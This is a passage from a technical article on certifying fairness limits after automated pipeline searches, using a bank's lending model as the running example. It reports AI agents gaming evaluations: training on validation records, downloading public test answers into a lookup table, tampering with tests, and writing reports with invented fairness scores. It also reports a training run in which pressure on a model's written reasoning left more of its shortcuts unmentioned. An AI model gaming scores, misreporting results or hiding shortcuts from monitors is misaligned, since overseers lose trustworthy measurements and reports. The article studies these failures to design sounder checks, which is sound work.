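The difference resembles overtuning, except that it compares the selected pipeline with every candidate, not just earlier leaders. It can't be negative, and it somewhat exaggerates the loss because the best available pipeline's test score is partly luck.

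Independent attempts found pipelines about as good as those the continuous session found, but were worse at identifying them. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because each independent attempt designs its own validation split, so the scores aren't comparable, and an attempt with an easy split looks better than it is. They didn't test this hypothesis directly.

Running more agents can also make it harder to choose the best result. On 14 of the competitions, running three sessions in parallel raised the best available result from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen result only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the three agents could also message each other, the best available result was 68.6 and the chosen result fell to 58.9.

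### Changing how the finalists are scored

Brilliantov and colleagues tested whether a shared validation split would help with the problem of incomparable splits, using independent attempts and a 12-hour limit. Starting every attempt from the same simple pipeline and validation method cut the gap between the best available pipeline and the chosen one from 5.4 to 2.0 points. But the chosen pipelines didn't improve, beating 61.2% of human entries compared with 62.6% before. The gap shrank because the best available pipelines got worse, perhaps because the common starting point made the attempts less varied. Strict written instructions about validation cut the gap to 3.8 points and left the chosen result slightly higher, at 63.7%. The confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers say they can't draw strong conclusions.

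Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a much larger benefit from having separate software, rather than the agent, evaluate the pipelines. They gave agents 80% of the labelled data for training. The software scored each pipeline on another 10%, whose labels the agents never saw, and chose the final pipeline on the last 10%. In the comparison runs, agents split the data and reported scores themselves. Both versions were tested on 30 competitions using eight graphics processors.

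| Percentage of human entries beaten | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden, fixed evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

(The paper's text puts the benefit at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than these figures imply.) With self-reported scores, two more days of search gained nothing. The hidden evaluation changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. However, choosing the winner on the last 10% instead of the 10% used during the search made very little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from lucky splits and faulty scoring code, not from memorising the validation data. In one case a bug gave a perfect validation score whatever the split, and the search then built on that pipeline.

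A fixed split only partly helps the bank. It stops an agent from drawing a luckier split and makes the ranking of pipelines fairer, but it doesn't remove the sampling error that all pipelines share from being scored on the same 120 repaying borrowers in group B.

### Evidence that agents need not overfit

Agents can search for a long time without overfitting if the validation set is large and hidden from them. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran agents for up to several hundred iterations on eight tasks, including predicting income from census data. The agents saw only each model's score. Validation results closely tracked results on held-out data throughout the search on every task.

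They attribute this to how little information a good strategy contains. A second agent, given only the training data and a summary of the strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly 20 to 30 words), matched the first agent's validation result to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A strategy this short can't contain much detail about particular validation records.

In another experiment, the agents were told only whether each model beat the best so far, instead of being given its score. This is a stricter version of Blum and Hardt's Ladder, and the agents did as well or slightly better with it. It also allows a usable bound, because few feedback histories are possible. With 50 tries and seven improvements, there are about 14 million, since the first try always counts as an improvement. The earlier bound for a fixed list of models then applies, counting histories instead of models and dividing the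 5% risk of error among the seven improvements.

With the bank's 1,000 records, the margin on accuracy at the seventh improvement is 0.11, compared with 0.41 in the earlier calculation for 50 exact scores. For the equal opportunity gap, where the sample counts as only 100 people, the margin is still 0.33.

The smallest validation sets in these experiments had 5,000 examples, and the census task had 50,000. None of the experiments measured a fairness gap, so they provide little evidence about a score that depends on 120 people.

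### Raising the score without doing the task

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines tampering as changing what is measured instead of improving the solution, for example by rewriting the scoring script. Agents can also leave the scoring alone and use information they shouldn't have. How often agents do either depends heavily on what they can access and what they are told to do.

Bertran and colleagues deliberately encouraged overfitting. They told agents to maximise the validation result "at all costs" and let them read the validation records. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which reward memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints (37%), the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on validation records. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the strategy from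 a short summary. Because this was a stress test, the 37% rate isn't an estimate for normal use.

Agents can take shortcuts without such encouragement. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they checked the code by hand, they found integrity problems in five of the 11. In the worst case, the agent had downloaded the test answers from a public website and built a lookup table, which gave a perfect score. In the two mildest, it had chosen models already trained on a very similar task, which many people would accept. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent cheating when the answers are public. A bank's repayment records aren't public, so this particular shortcut would be hard to take with them.

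Some shortcuts use freedom that the task's designers forgot to restrict. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to invent better machine-learning methods, limits the size of the model. Without that limit, agents could score higher by submitting a bigger model instead of a better method. Similarly, if a task sets a fairness limit but no minimum approval rate, an agent could meet the limit by approving almost no one.

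*The Verification Horizon* (2026) found that, on software tasks with a hardened test environment, attempts in which an agent tampered with the tests or overfitted to the visible ones succeeded less often than average. This may be partly because agents resort to such methods on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

### A check that became a training target

One way to catch gaming is to read what the model writes while it works. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on this written reasoning by making it part of the score. The run was not part of any production model.

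During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is an increase in the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by its wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change in wording, but it doesn't show that the pressure caused the increase in shortcuts.

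A fairness constraint in a pipeline search has the same weakness. In both cases, people use a measurement as evidence of something they care about, and selecting for the measurement makes it weaker evidence.

The comparison fails in other ways. Google's run changed the model step by step, whereas a pipeline search picks among finished models. Written reasoning can also change while the behaviour it describes stays the same, but a fairness gap is calculated from a model's decisions, so with the data and formula fixed, the model can't reduce it without deciding differently about someone. X-hacking, where the search selects a model for its explanation, is a closer parallel to Google's run. The remedies also differ, because testing on new applicants can show that a gap was small by luck, but more samples of the same reasoning wouldn't reveal the shortcuts it leaves out.

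The Google case applies more directly to agents that build pipelines. If the bank kept only runs whose logs never mentioned manipulating the fairness score, it could still select runs that manipulated the score without mentioning it.

### Agents with a fairness requirement

Very few experiments have given such agents a fairness requirement. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent for developing fairer models and reports significant performance improvements. In the most informative test, *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter asked two agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build a skin cancer classifier that works equally well on light and dark skin.

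Each agent had 20 search steps per run and did seven runs with each of four instructions. The first didn't mention fairness. The second added "Be fair towards skin tone." The third was to minimize the difference in AUC between light and dark skin, and the fourth added suggested methods, such as giving some groups more weight. Richter and colleagues then tested the pipelines on 656 images from a separate dataset.

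More specific instructions changed the code but didn't make the classifiers fairer. With the first two instructions, AIDE's pipelines never used the skin-tone column. With the third, three of seven correctly measured fairness and tried to improve it, and with the fourth, all seven did. But AUC for the darkest skin was often close to random guessing, and reweighting couldn't fix that. Pipelines written by experts were more accurate and fairer. Some AIDE runs never executed a pipeline successfully but still produced reports with invented results, so a compliance officer who read only the report would have seen a made-up fairness score.

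These results may not hold for current agents, because the language models the agents used, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were far behind the best ones by late 2026. The test could also have missed a modest improvement. If each of two groups had 328 images, 80 of them cancerous, and AUC was about 0.7, the standard error of the AUC gap would be about 0.05.

More importantly, fairness appeared only in the instructions, while predictive performance guided the search. The experiment therefore shows whether agents follow a request, not whether they overfit to a fairness score. Richter and colleagues also didn't compare fairness on the validation and test data, and the test images came from a different source, which could have changed the gap by itself.

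Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would answer the question. Researchers would take a large dataset, such as the half-million bank account applications that Cruz and colleagues used, give each search a validation set of about 1,000 people, and measure the true gap on the remaining records. With 15,000 qualified people in each group, the standard error of the equal opportunity gap would be about 0.005.

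Agents and an ordinary search would get the same gap limit of 0.05 and the same number of attempts. Some agents would see the exact gap, some would see only a pass or fail, and some would write the evaluation themselves, while a control group would optimise accuracy alone. The researchers would repeat the experiment with many validation sets, because by chance a single set can make every pipeline scored on it look better than it is. For every candidate, they would record both gaps and each group's approval rate, and they would inspect the winning code for changes to the data or the scoring. The main result would be how often pipelines that passed in validation truly exceeded the limit, and whether this happened more often with agents than with the ordinary search.

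## Ways to check a constraint after a search

An experiment of that kind would show how often searches return models that break their limit. A bank about to deploy one model needs to know whether that model breaks its limit, and the validation score isn't enough to tell. *OmniFair* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the user specifies the groups, the metric and the largest gap allowed, and the software reweights the training examples until the model meets that limit on validation data. Zhang and colleagues caution that the model may still not meet the limit on other test sets.

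### A safety test on untouched data

Seldonian algorithms return a model only when they have high confidence that it meets the user's limit. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, describe a recent version:

1. Split the data into a search part and a test part.
2. Use the search part to choose one candidate that seems likely to pass.
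3. Measure the candidate's gap on the test part and calculate an upper confidence bound on its size.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

At 95% confidence, the bound is roughly the absolute value of the measured gap plus 1.96 standard errors. The method stops after one failure, because testing candidates until one passes would bring back the selection problem.

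The bank has 1,000 test records, including about 600 repaying borrowers in group A and 120 in group B. Even if a model's measured equal opportunity gap were zero, the upper bound would be about 0.08, above the limit of 0.05. The method would reject every model with ordinary approval rates, however fair it was.

The guarantee is that at most 5% of all runs return a model that breaks the limit. It doesn't mean that 95% of the returned models comply. Suppose 90% of the bank's candidates truly break the limit and 5% of those pass by chance, while 80% of the compliant candidates pass. Out of 1,000 runs, 45 would return a model that breaks the limit and 80 would return one that meets it, so 36% of the returned models would be non-compliant. If the search proposed a larger share of compliant candidates, more runs would pass and a larger share of the returned models would comply.

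Luo and colleagues applied the test to representations, which are recoded versions of a dataset that other people can use to build their own models. To cover all such models, they trained an adversary to guess each person's group from the recoded data. The gap in the adversary's guesses estimates the worst gap any later model could have. A bank certifying a single lending model doesn't need the adversary. They used three datasets (Adult, a set of health records, and Californian census data). They reserved a tenth of the training records for the safety test and set the confidence level at 90%.

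The method kept the gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a model in at least 90%. Four of the six competing methods could meet the limit on validation data but often broke it on test data. Each setting had only 20 runs, which is too few to confirm the guarantee precisely, because even with no failures the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

### Candidates that overfit before the test

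The search part of the data has the same weakness as any validation set. Luo and colleagues' search repeatedly calculates the confidence bound on the same records, so it can settle on a candidate that seems certain to pass the final test but then fails it. To counter this, they widen the margin by a factor α during the search and leave the final test unchanged. (Their formula multiplies the whole bound by α, which wouldn't change whether the bound is below zero, so α presumably applies to the width of the confidence interval.) The table shows the results on Adult with a strict limit of 0.035 and 99% confidence.

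| Factor α | Runs that returned a model | Average AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0% | | |
| 1.75 | 90% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.0 | 100% | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 2.25 to 3.0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Every candidate failed the safety test with little or no widening, while too much widening let every candidate pass with an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The useful range in between was narrow. In the main experiments, at 90% confidence, the widening factor made little difference.

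The small test set may have contributed to this result. A tenth of the Adult training records is about 2,500 people, a third of them women. If a model predicts "yes" for half of each group, the margin at 99% confidence is about 0.055, so the model fails even if the measured gap is zero. With a gap of zero, the margin is small enough to pass only if the model predicts "yes" for fewer than about 11% of people or more than 89%.

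### How many people a certificate needs

Certifying a limit takes more data than failing to find a violation. The bank has to show that the gap is below 0.05, so the test starts from the assumption that it isn't. If only gaps in group A's favour count and the groups are the same size, the number of people needed in each is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (limit − true gap)²

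The 1.645 gives a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model whose gap is exactly at the limit. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing a model whose true gap equals the one used in the formula. For approval rates near 30% and a true gap of 0.03, the required sample is 6.18 × 0.42 / 0.02², or about 6,500 people per group.

| True gap | People needed per group to certify a gap below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,600 |
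| 0.02 | 2,900 |
| 0.03 | 6,500 |
| 0.04 | 26,000 |

The amount of data a check needs depends mostly on how far the model is from the limit. Constrained searches tend to choose models that barely comply, and these take more data to check. With 6,500 people per group, a model passes only if its measured gap is at most 0.037.

The bank needs more records if the groups differ in size. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, it needs about 20,000 randomly drawn people instead of 13,000. It could reduce that number by collecting extra records from group B, as long as it draws them at random from that group. Testing equal opportunity requires even more records, because only borrowers who repaid count. With true positive rates of 80% and 77% and the bank's usual mix of applicants, a test would need about 27,000 records, but the bank has only 5,000.

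These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is reasonable for samples this large. The inequality behind the earlier bound for fixed candidates avoids the approximation but would require about 13,000 people per group instead of 6,500. Luo and colleagues also tried that inequality and found it too conservative for their datasets.

### Testing several finalists

A bank that tests only one candidate may have no model to use if that candidate fails. It could test several, but each extra test raises the chance that a non-compliant one passes. With 20 non-compliant finalists and a 5% error rate for each test, the chance that at least one passes is up to 64%.

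*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a configuration as a multiple testing problem. For each configuration, the method uses fresh data to calculate a p-value, which is the largest probability of a result at least this good if the configuration's risk exceeded the limit. It then applies a correction that keeps the chance of passing any configuration that exceeds the limit below a chosen level δ. The user can choose among the configurations that pass, even by comparing their accuracy on the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them together. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

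The simplest correction is Bonferroni, which tests each of N configurations at level δ/N. Fixed-sequence testing orders the configurations before looking at the test data, then tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. It can pass a non-compliant configuration only if it passes the first non-compliant one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The table compares the two corrections on five invented finalists, with δ = 0.05.

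| Order | Accuracy | p-value | Bonferroni (level 0.01) | Fixed sequence (level 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 0.004 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 76.5% | 0.02 | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 77.5% | 0.03 | Fail | Pass |
| 4 | 78.5% | 0.20 | Fail | Fail |
| 5 | 79.0% | 0.04 | Fail | Not tested |

The fixed sequence gives the bank a model with 77.5% accuracy, and Bonferroni gives it one with 75.0%. But if the fourth configuration had been tested first, the fixed sequence would have passed no configurations. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies these methods to locating sounds, also warns that a good order is hard to find when there are many configurations.

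The Bonferroni correction doesn't require ordering the finalists, and the sample size it needs grows slowly with the number of finalists. In the example with a true gap of 0.03, giving one compliant finalist an 80% chance of passing takes about 10,500 people per group if there are five finalists, 14,000 if there are 20, and 22,000 if there are 500. Testing 500 finalists takes about 3.4 times as many people per group as testing one.

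In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) find the Pareto front on one part of the data, rank its configurations by how likely they are to pass, and run the fixed sequence in that order on another part. They tuned a language model to classify text with less computation while limiting the loss of accuracy, choosing among 6,480 configurations and allowing a 10% chance of breaking the limit. Over 100 random splits of the data for one task, selection without a correction for multiple tests broke the limit more than 10% of the time, even when the chosen configuration had passed its own test. All the corrected methods stayed below 10%. Pareto Testing also found configurations that needed less computation than those found by a fixed sequence ordered by p-value alone.

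Those experiments measured accuracy and computing cost, not fairness. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) includes a fairness experiment on Adult and presents a search designed around the final test. If the limit on error is 5%, for example, a test with 5,000 people and 90% confidence accepts a measured error of at most about 3.5%. The search therefore concentrates on configurations with an error near 3.5%, since a much lower error usually means a worse result on the other objective. It did better than other search methods in almost all comparisons, and 50 trials matched a grid of more than 6,000 points.

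In the Adult experiment, however, the guarantee covered only the error rate. The demographic parity gap was minimised but not certified. A bank with a fairness limit would have to certify the gap and minimise the error rate instead. It would also need more data, because an error rate is estimated from everyone in the sample, while the precision of a gap depends mainly on the size of the smaller group.

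A model can pass the test without being the best available trade-off. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, proved that the measured Pareto front contains a good approximation to every truly optimal model but can also contain models far from optimal. They also showed that estimating several objectives at once requires dividing the permitted error among them. For four objectives, this widens each margin by about 17% under the earlier bound.

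### Separate data for the constraint during training

Cotter and colleagues tried to produce better candidates, whereas a safety test only rejects bad ones. They split the data in half during training. One half sets the model's parameters, and the other sets the penalty for breaking each constraint, so the penalty rises when the model violates a constraint on records it hasn't memorised. In theory, the error in the constraints then depends on the number of constraints and the size of the second half, but not on the model's complexity.

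They compared this with using all the data for both purposes. The table shows the largest constraint violation and the error rate on test data, averaged over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data | Error, shared data | Error, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
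| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Setting the penalties on separate data reduced the violation on three datasets but raised the error by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, probably in part because the model learned from half as many records. It made almost no difference on the business listings, where the model still had a violation of 0.040 on the data used to set the penalties, so poor generalisation wasn't the only problem there. In a simulation, the benefit was greatest for the most complex neural network and smallest for a linear model.

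The average violation was still slightly positive on Adult and COMPAS, so some runs must have broken a limit. The second half of the data also influenced the model, so it can't serve as the final test. A bank using this method would need three separate sets of records, or four if it also ran a pipeline search.

### Cheaper safeguards during the search

Several simpler measures make a misleading score less likely, though none gives a guarantee.

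**Cross-validation.** Repeated cross-validation reduced overtuning in the experiments on accuracy, and it should help more directly with a fairness gap. If the bank keeps its 1,000 test records aside and runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 4,000, each configuration is scored on about 480 repaying borrowers in group B instead of 120. That roughly halves the standard error, from 0.045 to 0.022. The search takes about five times as long, or 25 times with five repetitions. Repetition reduces the noise from how the software splits the records, but it can't add people to group B. Cross-validation also scores five models trained on parts of the data rather than the single model the bank will deploy.

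With **stratification**, the software can give every fold the same mix of groups and outcomes. This changes little for 120 people, but if a group has only 25 repaying borrowers, about one in ten randomly drawn folds would contain two or fewer of them, and the gap in those folds would be meaningless. Stratification makes the folds comparable, but it doesn't make the whole file more representative.

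The bank can search with **a stricter limit** than its policy requires, such as 0.03 instead of 0.05. In the earlier table of five configurations, this would replace configuration 3 with configuration 5 and lower accuracy from 78.5% to 75.0%. The bank can base the search limit on the final test's threshold. If the test accepts a measured gap of at most 0.037, a search that aims for 0.049 will usually fail it. Luo and colleagues' results show the danger of making the limit too strict.

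**Reshuffled splits.** The software can draw a new split for each configuration instead of scoring them all on the same validation set. Schneider and colleagues found that this slightly increased overtuning across all their settings combined. It helped when the search used a single split and scored models by AUC. There, it lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% and brought the chosen configuration 0.006 closer to the best one tried, but it also increased the overstatement of the chosen configuration's AUC by 0.055.

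That combination is poorly suited to checking a compliance limit. When every configuration has its own split, their sampling errors are less alike, so the best score is likely to owe more to luck, as in the earlier calculation with 20 candidates. A bank might reshuffle to choose a better model, but it shouldn't then compare the winning score with its limit.

**Early stopping** can end a search when the expected improvement is smaller than the noise in the scores. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, this reduced overtuning by about 24% in cases where overtuning occurred. They consider the effect fairly small and suggest that stopping too early can miss better configurations. The experiment used Bayesian optimisation with five-fold cross-validation, which already limits overtuning.

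**Limited access to the test data.** The bank can store the test records where the search software can't read them and log every use. If it wants to allow five attempts, it can test each at the 1% level. This keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%, provided that the analysts see only "fail" after each unsuccessful attempt. They then learn nothing else about the records, so they can't tailor the next candidate to them. If the analysts see the measured gap each time, they can adjust to it, and the calculation no longer holds.

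### The cost of reserving data

Reserved data can't be used to train or choose a model, which is a serious drawback when the dataset is small. Schneider and colleagues report that Lévesque (2018) tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that choosing the winner on a separate selection set made the final models less accurate on new data, because it left less data for the search. Reshuffling the splits and choosing the winner by the statistical model's predictions both improved the results.

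That is good evidence against using a separate set to pick the most accurate model. It is weaker evidence against using one for a final check on a limit, because a slightly less accurate model with a reliable fairness estimate may be more useful to the bank than a slightly more accurate one whose fairness gap is unknown. How much is lost by reserving records also depends on the size of the dataset. Luo and colleagues reserved only a tenth of the training records and still returned a model in at least 90% of the main runs, but their datasets had between 41,000 and 195,000 records. At the bank, a tenth of the file would contain about 60 repaying borrowers from group B.

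After the chosen configuration passes, the bank could recover the lost data by retraining it on all the records. The new model would probably be a little more accurate, but the certificate wouldn't cover it, because retraining the same pipeline can change its fairness gap considerably, as the experiments with random seeds showed. The bank should deploy the exact model it tested, or test the retrained one on new records.

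If the bank has too little data for a certificate at 0.05, it can report the confidence interval, accept a looser limit or a lower confidence level, or wait for more records. Dropping the reserved test would let the search use every record, but the bank would then have only a selected score to compare with its limit.

### What a certificate doesn't cover

All these methods deal with sampling error, and some also reduce memorisation during training. A degenerate solution, such as a model that rejects everyone, can still pass them all, and more data only strengthens the evidence that it meets the constraint.

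The bank can exclude such models by adding limits, such as a minimum true positive rate for each group. Learn then Test handles several limits by taking the largest of a configuration's p-values. It doesn't need to correct further for the number of limits, because a model that breaks a limit can pass overall only if it also passes the test for that limit. Adding limits does make a good model less likely to pass. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests, it has a 64% chance of passing both. The extra limits would catch a model that refuses everyone, but they wouldn't catch every model that closes a gap by making one group worse off.

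A test does not show that the bank chose a suitable metric, so the bank should also write down the metric, the groups and the limit before running the test.

The guarantees also assume that future applicants come from the same population as the test records. Luo and colleagues point out that demographic parity is partly protected, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. If a recession makes more borrowers default but the same kinds of people apply, the gap in approval rates stays the same, while the equal opportunity gap may change. If different kinds of people start to apply, both gaps can change. A certificate based on Boston data would not have applied to the rural mortgage applications described earlier. A bank that expands into a new area would need to repeat the test with applicants from that area.
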